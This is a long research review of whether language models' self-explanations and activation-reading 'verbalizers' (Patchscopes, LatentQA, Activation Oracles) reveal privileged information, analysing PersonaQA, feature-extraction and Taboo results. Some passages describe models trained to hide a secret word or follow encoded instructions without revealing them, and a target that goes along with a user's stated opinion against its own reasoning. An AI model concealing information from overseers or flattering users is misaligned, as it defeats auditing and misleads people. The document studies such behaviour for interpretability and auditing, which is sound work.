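Explanations probably don't help by teaching the predictor which patients really are ill, even on the six of seven tasks that have true labels, because the targets are often wrong themselves. GPT-5.2 was right on about 67% of the records, averaged over the six tasks. By the earlier formula, raising the predictor's own accuracy by *d* would improve its forecast accuracy by (2 × 0.67 − 1)*d*, or about 0.34*d*. The actual gain for GPT-5.2 was 9.6 points, so *d* would have to be about 28 points. This would mean improving from 60% to 88%, for example, on tasks where no target averaged more than 68%. Gemma 3 27B was right only 49.5% of the time, so knowing the true labels would be almost useless for predicting its answers, yet its explanations raised forecast accuracy by ten points.

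The formula ignores shared errors, but the conclusion doesn't depend on small differences. Low accuracy has roughly the same effect here as balancing did for Hase and Bansal.

Readers can still learn conventional opinion from an explanation, and that may predict a model's answers better than the truth does. One diabetes pair describes a woman with prediabetic glucose, high insulin and high genetic risk. The target model's answer is that she does not have diabetes, and its explanation is that prediabetic levels are below the diagnostic threshold. The second record is the same except that her insulin and genetic risk are low. Anyone who knows the usual risk factors can tell that her risk has fallen and that the answer will probably still be no.

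General knowledge is less useful in one of the heart disease pairs. The target classifies a man with normal cholesterol and blood pressure as healthy, and the second record gives him borderline cholesterol and high blood pressure. These changes clearly raise his risk, but medical knowledge isn't enough to predict whether they raise it enough to change this target's answer. Pairs like this are a better test of an explanation, and experimenters could pick them out by checking whether the changed features count for or against the target's original answer.

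The swap controls for conventional opinion because another family's explanation teaches it too. It also controls for differences in quality between explainers, which is less obvious. Suppose that Claude's explanations are clearer or contain better medicine than the others. They will help predictors forecast Claude, but after the swap they will also help them forecast GPT-5 and Gemini. If *q* is the benefit that a family's explanations bring to the forecast of any target, then

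difference for a family = its own *q* − the average *q* of the other four.

These five differences would add up to zero, so they couldn't all be positive. In practice the sum is only approximately zero, because some pairs of families give matching answers more often than others. The measured differences are all positive, so something in the explanations must fit the target that wrote them. The control therefore separates general medical and economic knowledge from knowledge of the model quite well in the difference column, though the raw NSG doesn't separate them at all.

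The part of the gain that remains after the swap may still come from faithful explanations. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both judge diabetes mainly by glucose, an explanation that cites glucose as the main factor is accurate for both, and swapping will make no difference. The swap measures how much of an explanation is specific to one model, so a faithful explanation of reasoning that the models share would score zero.

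### The same answer for different reasons

Models that give the same answer can have different reasons for it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example from the employee records. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the fact that she had joined less than three years ago, while Sonnet put most weight on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the second record, she had a postgraduate degree and had been with the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when they read the target's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

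This shows how the target's own explanation can help, but it doesn't establish where the explanation came from. GPT-5.2 may have access to the process that produced its answer. Or it may give the general claim that new employees tend to leave whenever someone asks about an employee, without drawing on anything about how it made the particular decision. The text and the advantage would be the same in either case. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

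A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could also draw on that text in its explanation. This can't be the only source of the advantage, since the Gemma 3 models don't write out their reasoning first and still showed a small advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept their advantage with reasoning switched off.

Tone and style may matter too, because the swap doesn't hold them constant either. An explanation that says a patient "just" falls short of the threshold suggests to the predictor that a small change could reverse the answer. Another model may give the same answer with more confidence. Some evidence suggests that confidence is informative. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved forecasts by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. A hedge that reflects how close the target came to the other answer is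 information about the target, but it isn't an accurate list of reasons.

The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the target's observable behaviour, because the other model never studied that behaviour. It only explained its own answer, which matched the target's. Someone who had read GPT-5.2's predictions for fifty other employees might have noticed that it gives great weight to length of service. Evidence of privileged information would require the target's own explanation to beat one written by a model that had seen many of the target's past answers.

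A simpler check would use the existing data, which include the other model's answer to the second record in each swap. If that answer matches the target's, the other model's reasons should also lead to the right forecast, so any remaining advantage for the target's own explanation is more likely to come from wording. If the answers differ, as in the employee example, the advantage is more likely to come from differences in which factors affect the two models' answers. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much of the advantage comes from each.

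### Questions about facts and questions about methods

The hummingbird problem should be worst for tasks that depend on many separate facts. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test from yes/no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news articles, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

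Hase and Potts found a similar pattern when they trained models to write more informative reasoning. Their follow-up questions invert the original (for example, asking for the least instead of the most) or apply it to something new, such as a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Before training, reading the target model's reasoning made predictions of its answers 1.5 points more accurate than seeing only its original answer, both on logical inference and on questions about justice. After training, the gain rose to 2.4 points for inference and 3 points for justice.

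On legal questions and everyday moral judgments, forecasts also improved, but so did those of the predictor that saw only the target's original answer. Training had made the target's answers more consistent, and so easier to predict even without its reasoning, which means better reasoning explains little of the improvement. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, forecasts did not improve, possibly because each answer depends on a different fact. A model's reasoning about the density of one gas may show how it compares densities, but not whether it knows the density of another.

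Hase and Potts obtained much larger improvements with follow-ups that required no new facts. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and asked the predictor what the target would have answered without it. On the inference task, the share of hint-induced changes that the predictor detected rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. The predictor without access to the reasoning did not improve, so the improvement here clearly depended on the reasoning.

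Pairs that differ only in a hint avoid the hummingbird problem, but they can bring back label leakage. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the target writes in its reasoning that most people would call it wrong but that it will go along with her opinion, and then it answers no. The predictor can copy "wrong" from this reasoning as its forecast for the question without the hint. The reasoning is still useful, since a user would want to know that the target had followed her opinion. However, training on hints did not improve forecasts on the other kind of follow-up, and it barely helped with hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

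## Factual tests of activation readers that can be passed without activations

When a model explains its own answer, a reader can't tell from the text whether the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer. Some researchers therefore use a language model, called a *verbalizer*, to put the content of the target model's activations into words. If a verbalizer works as intended, it provides privileged information about the target. But researchers have often tested verbalizers with objective questions that a language model can answer without any activations, such as which currency New Zealand uses.

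### Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With each layer, the activation includes more information from the surrounding text and from what the model learned in training. Halfway through the layers, the activation for "States" in "United States" may represent the country rather than the word.

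Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a way to read a single activation without training anything:

1. Run the target on a text that mentions the United States, and copy the activation of "States" at some layer ℓ.
2. Start the verbalizer, often a copy of the target, on a separate prompt such as "The largest city in x".
3. At layer ℓ\* of this run, overwrite the activation of "x" with the copied one.
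4. Let the run continue and read the words that the verbalizer generates.

If *h*(ℓ, *i*) is the target's activation for token *i* at layer ℓ, and *h̄* is the corresponding activation in the verbalizer, the replacement is

*h̄*(ℓ\*, *i*\*) ← *f*(*h*(ℓ, *i*)).

The function *f* leaves its input unchanged when the verbalizer is a copy of the target, but it can be a learned conversion when they are different models. The verbalizer never receives the original text.

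The method is brittle because an activation from a middle layer can be quite unlike what the verbalizer normally has at the point of insertion. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore trains the verbalizer to handle such input. Its method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), supplies the activations of many tokens at once and lets the user ask any question about them.

The training data come from conversations in which an instruction affects how an assistant behaves. For example, the instruction might be to act as a pirate, and the user might ask, "What color is the sky?" The target processes this text, and its activations from layer 15 go into the bottom of the verbalizer, followed by a question about how the assistant will speak. Training adjusts the verbalizer until it answers that the assistant will speak like a pirate. Pan and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview to write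 the 16,732 items, which cover goals, personas and passages of information.

They also noticed that the instruction's activations still carry traces of its words, so the verbalizer could find "pirate" there and learn nothing more general. For part of the training, they therefore supplied only the activations of the user's message, which the instruction still influences somewhat because the target processed the two together.

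### The feature-extraction test

Both groups tested their verbalizers on *feature extraction*. Each question comes from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. The target model is given a text containing the subject, and the verbalizer must name the object. In one item, the text is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the verbalizer must complete "The official currency of x".

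Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether an activation still carries such attributes once separated from its context. They compared Patchscopes with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise the object from activations. The target was GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one.

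This comparison favours a method with its own knowledge. The probe can only give answers that occur in its training examples, and it scored 5.0% on chief executives, compared with 47.8% for Patchscopes. The verbalizer is a language model that may recall the chief executive's name by itself once the activation has identified the company. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the replacement can add information. They claim only that the verbalizer's later computation can decode the answer from the activation, which can be true even if the activation doesn't contain the whole answer.

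They also kept only facts that GPT-J stated correctly when it read the subject and relation as text. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a fact GPT-J doesn't know can't be in its activations. But GPT-J would therefore score 100% from the text by construction, whereas Patchscopes scored between 18% and 92%. The experiment could measure how much of GPT-J's knowledge Patchscopes recovers, but comparing Patchscopes with a text-only reader would have been pointless.

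Pan and colleagues used the test to validate LIT on an established task before trying new ones. LIT beat earlier verbalizers by an average of 38.2 percentage points and linear probes by 32.2.

### A model that reads only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, also presented at ICML, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison by giving a model the input text and the question without any activations. This *text-only baseline* serves the same purpose as the no-explanation control in tests of simulatability. The target, the verbalizer and the text-only model all started from the same model, either Llama 3.1 or Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct answers, which for the two verbalizers is averaged over the target's layers 1 to 15.

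| Task (number of questions) | Llama 3: LIT | Llama 3: Patchscopes | Llama 3: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country of origin (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
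| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Product's maker (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average of the six tasks | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbalizer did better than the model that saw only the text. Li and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't require privileged information.

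The tie between LIT and the text-only model on Llama 3 depends partly on the averaging, which gives the 36 questions about food as much weight as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. LIT was significantly better on both athlete tasks. If every question counts equally, LIT scores about 0.71 on Llama 3 and the text-only model 0.66. The text-only model stays ahead on Ministral, 0.69 to 0.66, and much of its lead in the table comes from the constellation questions. The conclusion holds with either weighting, because a model without activations can clearly get most of the available score.

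### Rebuilding the text from the activations

Unlike the text-only baseline, the verbalizers did not receive the input text. To find out whether a verbalizer could still be answering from the text, Li and colleagues tested whether the text can be recovered from the activations. They trained an *inversion model* on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reconstruct text from the target's activations at layer 15. They then used it to reconstruct the feature-extraction inputs and gave the resulting text, with the question, to a language model that had no access to the activations.

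When the inversion model received the activations of all tokens, as LIT does, it reproduced sentences almost word for word. Its reconstructions scored about 95 for Llama 3 and 96 for Ministral on BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

With one activation, as in Patchscopes, reconstruction was much worse. The best BLEU score on Llama 3's activations was 13, from a small model called T5-Base, while Llama 3 itself reached only 6. T5-Base often recovered the form of a sentence but got the details wrong. For example, it changed a move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year.

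The next table gives the resulting accuracy for Llama 3, averaged over the six tasks.

| What the answering model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All activations, LIT, layers 1 to 15 | 0.64 |
| All activations, LIT, layer 15 only | 0.61 |
| Text rebuilt from all activations | 0.64 |
| One activation, Patchscopes, all attempts | 0.38 |
| One activation from layer 15, Patchscopes, one attempt | 0.10 |
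| Text rebuilt from one activation by T5-Base | 0.31 |
| Text rebuilt from one activation by Llama 3 | 0.26 |

An ordinary Llama 3 answered as well from the text rebuilt from all activations as from the original text. So LIT could in principle get its whole average score by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. Inversion did better on average than a verbalizer limited to a single layer, but it did not always do better, although Li and colleagues write that it does. LIT at layer 15 was ahead on athletes' positions (0.68 to 0.58) and sports (0.83 to 0.76).

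They also tried an answering model that had the same question-and-answer training as LIT, but with text in place of activations. This model is the closest match to LIT, but it averaged only 0.54 on the reconstructed text. It did worst on sports, where it scored 0.39 and the ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.76 from the same text. The text therefore contained enough information to do better, and the training on text seems to have made this model worse at using it. The equivalent Ministral model scored 0.77 on sports, so the problem may be specific to the Llama 3 version.

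The results for a single activation are harder to interpret. The T5-Base reconstructions led to the right currency in 44% of cases, more than Patchscopes achieved, although a reconstruction that names the wrong stadium should be of little use for factual questions. Some of these answers may be correct by luck, since the currency is still right if the inversion model replaces one country that uses the dollar with another.

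An inversion model's output could also include information the target model had computed about the input. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because they trained the inversion model to reproduce the exact text.

### Why a tie does not settle where the answer came from

A verbalizer could name New Zealand's currency in two ways. It could recover the words "New Zealand" from the target's activations and supply "dollar" from its own training. Or, if the target had already retrieved "dollar" while processing the text, the verbalizer could decode that answer directly from the activations. Only the second way would reveal something that the target added to its input.

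When the verbalizer is a copy of the target, it scores about the same whether it recovers the subject and recalls the fact itself or reads an answer the target has already retrieved. Let *k* be the share of facts that the shared model can recall from text, and *r* the share of inputs from which the verbalizer can recover the subject. If recovery and recall are independent, the first route scores *rk*, which is close to *k* when reconstruction is nearly perfect because *r* is then close to 1. The second route scores at most about *k*, because the target can't retrieve facts it hasn't learned. The text-only model also scores *k*, which is 0.64 for Llama 3.

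Li and colleagues say they would expect the verbalizers to beat the text-only model if the verbalizers were using privileged knowledge. This seems wrong when the verbalizer and the target are copies of the same model, since the target has no extra facts to contribute. In that case, a tie would be expected whether or not the verbalizer uses privileged knowledge.

The tie also doesn't show that LIT ignores the activations. LIT never sees the input text, so it can only get from the activations that a question is about New Zealand. Without them, it would have to guess common answers and could hardly name the right currency 79% of the time. One of its mistakes even repeats words from the target's input. Asked for the official currency, LIT replied that New Zealand's was "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin".

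Feature extraction can still show whether information about the input remains in the activations. If the subject could not be recovered from some layer, a verbalizer reading that layer would do badly. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the text from only the last token's activation, average accuracy was lower at layer 7 (0.21) than at layer 15, which suggests that this activation contains more information about the input in the middle layers. When they used all activations, accuracy was 0.64 at both layers.

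A verbalizer from another family might separate the two routes, because it would know different facts. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations with LIT, but it averaged only 0.08. Ministral scored 0.68 from text alone, so it knows most of the facts and presumably failed to identify the subject. For a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

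They also suggest choosing questions that the target and verbalizer answer differently. Suppose someone trained the target to answer that New Zealand uses the franc and left the verbalizer unchanged. A verbalizer that recovers only the country's name will output "dollar", while one that reads the target's answer will output "franc". Li and colleagues apply the same idea in PersonaQA, a test about invented people who appear only in the target's training data.

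### Scoring rules that favour one method or another

An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. This puts the text-only model at a disadvantage, because a chat model may use all 20 on an introduction, while LIT usually answers in one short sentence. Li and colleagues think a text-only model might score higher still if it were allowed more tokens or trained to answer briefly. The text-only model's longer answers may also explain some of LIT's advantage on the athlete tasks, though nobody has tested this.

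Matching a single word can also give credit to an output that doesn't answer the question. When Patchscopes was used to identify the maker of a PlayStation controller, its output began by describing something named "4 Pro" as a Sony exclusive. This meets the criterion because it contains "Sony", but it doesn't identify the controller's maker.

Patchscopes also gets many attempts at each question. Li and colleagues insert each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn, which gives 32 outputs for Llama 3, and count a question as correct if any output contains the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same rule. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 32 would succeed 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). Real attempts resemble one another, so the effect is smaller, but probably still large. With a single attempt at layer 15, the average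 fell from 0.38 to 0.10, though some of that fall may come from a poor pair of layers. The text-only model had one attempt per question and still did much better than Patchscopes.

The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average for Llama 3 rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The score for athletes' sports reached 0.86, higher than either LIT or the text-only model scored in the main results. The average was still well below 0.64, but because the way the tests were run changed it by 11 points, comparisons with Patchscopes that rest on small differences are unreliable. The experiment also doesn't replicate the original exactly, since it used newer models, fewer layers and no additional sentences about each subject.

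The wording of the question also affects LIT's answers. LIT got New Zealand's currency right when the prompt asked for the "monetary unit" instead of the "official currency". Across all tasks, rewording the prompt lowered its accuracy by an average of 4.4 points. When the prompt stated that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer agreed with it.

### Replies and a test with a hidden instruction

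Neither group appears to have published a direct reply, though Li and colleagues thank both Ghandeharioun and Pan for conversations. In discussing LIT's limits, Pan and colleagues argue that its good reading scores are evidence against hallucination. The scores make it unlikely that LIT invents answers unrelated to the input, but they are weak evidence about the target's own knowledge, because a verbalizer that recovers the subject and recalls the rest itself would get the same scores.

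The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *LatentQA* presents the verbalizer as a more expressive probe. Its expressiveness lets it answer open-ended questions but also makes a correct answer harder to interpret. This is because a verbalizer has a language model's general knowledge, while a linear probe's only information about currencies comes from its training examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains verbalizers on more varied data, criticises earlier work for testing them too narrowly and calls for practical tasks on which other methods can serve as baselines.

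Pan and colleagues' other reading test is harder to pass from the text alone. The target model receives a hidden instruction, for example to pretend to be the mathematician Claude Shannon. When a user asks for a sentence containing "antidote", it replies with one about a codebreaker and encryption. Someone who sees only this exchange can't tell whether the persona is Shannon or Alan Turing. LIT receives only the activations of the user's message, but its accuracy at identifying hidden instructions was 10.8 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which read both the message and the reply.

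World knowledge can't easily explain this advantage, because GPT-4 presumably had at least as much of it as a model with 8 billion parameters. The activations must have carried information that was missing from the visible conversation. But the hidden instruction was part of the target's input, so anyone with the full input could have read it. The test shows that LIT can recover part of the input that an observer lacks, which would be useful for an audit. Like feature extraction, it doesn't show that LIT can report what the target adds to its input.

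## Invented people as a test of what activations reveal

When a fact such as New Zealand's currency is stored in both the target and the verbalizer, a correct answer doesn't show which model it came from. Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, a set of questions about invented people. They trained the target on texts about these people but usually did not train the verbalizer on them. Experimenters can check every answer against the texts, but general knowledge should be of no use because the facts are made up.

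PersonaQA has 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts. The target models, 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Ministral, were trained on these texts. The target's input is only "My name is" and a name. The verbalizer receives the resulting activations and completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

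Anyone can get most of these facts by asking the trained target, so they aren't quite privileged information. PersonaQA tests whether the verbalizer's answer comes from the target at all, which is a more basic question.

### Three versions of PersonaQA

In the original version, the attributes suit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, and his favourites include biryani and cricket. The verbalizer can guess Pakistan from his name, even though it can't have memorised his biography.

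PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same attributes at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and prefers Argentine barbecue and skiing, so a guess based on his name will usually be wrong. A verbalizer can still be right by luck if it names something popular, because shuffling doesn't change how many people like each sport.

PersonaQA-Fantasy removes that shortcut as well, because both names and attributes are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. A model that hasn't been trained on the texts is unlikely to produce either word.

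The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3. In the last column, LIT reads the target trained on the shuffled facts, but the score counts the original, stereotypical answers as correct.

| Attribute | Original, text only | Original, LIT | Shuffled, LIT | Fantasy, LIT | Shuffled target, original answers, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
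| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

LIT's accuracy on country falls from 0.72 to 0.03 when the names stop being informative, and to 0.00 when the countries are invented. With Ministral, it falls from 1.00 to 0.01 and then to 0.00. Someone who had seen only the original version might have concluded that LIT was reading the target, especially since the text-only model scored just 0.36. But the 20-token limit again lowered the text-only model's score, and that model also refused some questions.

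The 0.94 in the last column is the most informative figure. When LIT read a target that had been trained to place Mohammad Aziz in France, it usually answered Pakistan. It gave the stereotypical country even more often than with the target whose training supported the stereotype. That is hard to explain if LIT was reading countries from the activations.

In a related experiment with Patchscopes, Li and colleagues changed one model at a time. When neither model had learned the shuffled facts, average accuracy on them was 1% to 3%, depending on the layer. When only the target model had learned them, accuracy was 2% to 3%. It rose to between 19% and 35% when the verbalizer had learned them too.

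### What a score of zero can mean

A verbalizer could score zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy even if it were extracting information from the target model. It has never seen the word "Zephyrball", so it might detect that a person likes some ball game but be unable to name it. Removing every shortcut therefore makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The shuffled version is fairer here because its answers are ordinary words.

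The facts might also be missing from the activations. To check that the target had learned the Fantasy facts, Li and colleagues had it complete phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". It gave the right country 86% of the time and the right board game 50% of the time, while an untrained model scored zero on all six attributes. They report no such check for the shuffled facts. But the test phrases call for the attribute, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't. A network may store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text requires it, in which case a faithful verbalizer would find no such fact to report. LIT then couldn't be expected to answer France, but answering Pakistan would still be an error.

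A verbalizer can still recover some information when the target is about to use it. In another experiment, the target read a list of a person's shuffled attributes that ended with "Their name is". Patchscopes, with a verbalizer that had learned only the original attributes, produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases. It did best at the last layers, where the target was about to write the first name, but never produced a full name.

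### When the verbalizer has learned the invented facts

To find out how much the verbalizer's own knowledge matters, Li and colleagues made a larger Fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They ran two experiments in which the target and the verbalizer had learned different amounts.

In the experiment with two trained models, the target learned about all 200 people and the verbalizer learned about 160 of them, leaving the other 40 for the test. In the other experiment, the target was an ordinary Llama 3, and only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people. The table also shows how often the trained target correctly completed phrases about its training facts, and the accuracy of a linear probe on its activations.

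| Attribute | Trained target's recall | Both trained: LIT | Both trained: Patchscopes | Linear probe | Untrained target: LIT | Untrained target: Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
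| Sport | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Training the verbalizer raised LIT's average from zero to 0.24. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that verbalizers succeed when they share the target's knowledge. But the verbalizer's training data contained nothing about the 40 people in the test, so it couldn't have recalled their favourites. It had learned the invented words and which answers were possible. This may have let it name what it extracted from the activations, or it may have let it guess from a short list.

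Guessing could explain much of the score. With ten equally common answers, a random guess is right 10% of the time. If a quarter of the people share a favourite, a verbalizer that always names it will score 0.25. Li and colleagues report no guessing baseline for the experiment. The test group is also small, at 40 people. The 95% interval for a score of 0.24 is about 13 points either way, so LIT's results on single attributes provide little evidence.

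Patchscopes benefits even more from chance because it again gets 32 attempts per question. With at most ten possible answers, that rule alone could produce an average of 0.35. Li and colleagues confirmed the problem on the shuffled facts by giving an ordinary Llama 3 the text and 32 attempts. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, close to Patchscopes' 0.24 and 0.27 with the activations.

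### What the linear probe adds

The linear probe is a useful comparison because it adds no outside knowledge. The facts about the 40 test people are arbitrary, so the probe can do better than chance only if the activations represent "likes Zephyrball" similarly for different people. It averaged 0.25, no better than LIT.

This makes LIT's poor result weaker evidence against it. If a simple classifier can't extract the facts either, they may be hard to find in those activations or absent from them. On questions about country, the target model was right only 20% of the time, so even a verbalizer that read it perfectly might not have scored much higher than LIT's 0.20.

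The probe isn't a reliable upper limit, though. It learned from 160 people, about 16 for each possible answer, and had to find a pattern in 4,096 numbers. It also received the activation of only one token, while LIT received the activations of all tokens. A probe with more data might have found facts that both methods missed.

### Why the untrained target gives stronger evidence of confabulation

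LIT averaged 0.27 with the untrained target, slightly more than with the trained one. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the test with the untrained target covered people the verbalizer had learned about. But a verbalizer that only translated activations would have scored zero, since the target had never been trained on the invented facts.

*Confabulation* here means that a verbalizer reports material that isn't in the target. If both models have learned the facts, a correct answer could come from either of them, but if the target has learned none of them, a word like "Veloria" can come only from the verbalizer. Even a correct guess is then a false report, because it attributes to the target knowledge of a word that the target has never encountered.

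The result shows that LIT supplies an answer when the target's activations contain no relevant fact. It doesn't show that LIT would override a fact that is present. The 0.94 for stereotypical countries suggests that it might, but only if the activations contained the shuffled facts. A test with conflicting facts, like the one in which the target learns that New Zealand uses the franc, could show whether LIT does this if a probe confirmed that the learned fact is in the activations.

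The question may be part of the problem. "The country of origin for x" is about a person, so a verbalizer that recovers the name from the activations and recalls the country has arguably answered it. A prompt that allowed the answer "the model has no information about this person" would better test whether a verbalizer can distinguish its own knowledge from the target's, though the verbalizer would probably need training to use that option.

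### PersonaQA in Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* is the closest thing to a reply. One of its co-authors, Arnab Sen Sharma, had suggested the idea of PersonaQA to Li and colleagues. The original data weren't public, so the researchers rebuilt the shuffled version with guidance from PersonaQA's creators. They preferred it to the Fantasy version because it uses words that language models have already learned.

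The set has 100 invented people and 50,000 texts, and no person keeps an original attribute. The verbalizers, called activation oracles, were trained on about a million examples, including LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage. None of the activations in training came from a model that had learned about the invented people.

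With the full training, the oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The researchers conclude that the oracles extract some information that is in the target model's weights but not in the input.

Small model size therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since one of the open models has 70 billion parameters. We also can't conclude from the figure for Claude that size helps, because the researchers trained that oracle differently. They found that its accuracy hardly depended on the choice of training data.

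Some of the 14% may be guesswork. Shuffling doesn't change which answers are common, and a verbalizer learns in training to give short, plausible answers, which will be right by chance more often than the rambling output of an untrained one. A simple control would use the untrained-target experiment as a baseline. The oracle would get activations from the original model, which has never read about these people, and the share of questions it still answered correctly would be subtracted.

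The researchers defend the low scores mainly by suggesting that the target models' knowledge is brittle and so may not be robustly represented in the activations. After training, the targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but scored about 55%, close to chance, on yes/no questions such as whether her favourite sport is hockey. Yet the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes/no questions. If guessing doesn't explain that, the activations may contain information that the targets can't use to answer yes/no questions.

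### Planted secrets

*Activation Oracles* also includes tests in which the planted knowledge affects what the target does. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 are each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The target refuses when prompted to reveal its word, and the oracle reads the activations from that prompt. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading the model's internals.

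World knowledge helps little here, because nothing in the prompt points to "moon" rather than "gold". Taboo also avoids a weakness of PersonaQA. A model that has just been asked for its secret word should be more likely to represent that word than a model that has just read "My name is Maria Silva" is to represent a board game. This may be why Taboo gives clearer evidence that a verbalizer can read something from the target, although the two scores aren't comparable.

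Two other tests of secrets are less informative for this purpose. In one, the oracle must say whether the target has learned to treat its user as male or female. It scored 97%, but guessing would score about 50%. In the other, the target must follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, but the secret is in the target's input, so this test is closer to the hidden-instruction test in *LatentQA* than to a test of learned facts.

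In another design, the target and the original model receive the same prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the oracle receives the difference between their activations. Most of the prompt's contribution should cancel out, leaving the effect of the target's extra training on topics such as risky financial advice. An automated investigator that read the oracle's descriptions and could question both models identified the training topic about as well as it did with an existing method designed for such differences. However, investigators that could only question the models did almost as well, so little of this information was privileged.

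### Activation readers in 2026

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented and vague answers. Adam Karvonen, who led *Activation Oracles*, is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check. The paper introduces AObench, a set of tests that includes Taboo and PersonaQA. The paper's appendix describes PersonaQA as questions about the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), but in the earlier paper it tested learned facts. It is therefore unclear how much the new results apply to planted biographies.

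The average score on AObench, adjusted so that chance performance counts as zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing the LatentQA questions produced the largest single gain. Bauer and colleagues suspect that those questions encourage guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers. To create the new training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's own reasoning in two. It then writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

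One test in AObench takes activations from the same words after different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. An oracle that recovered only those words would fail, but one that recovered the earlier text could pass. The test can therefore show that an oracle recovers more than the immediate words, but not that it recovers more than the whole input.

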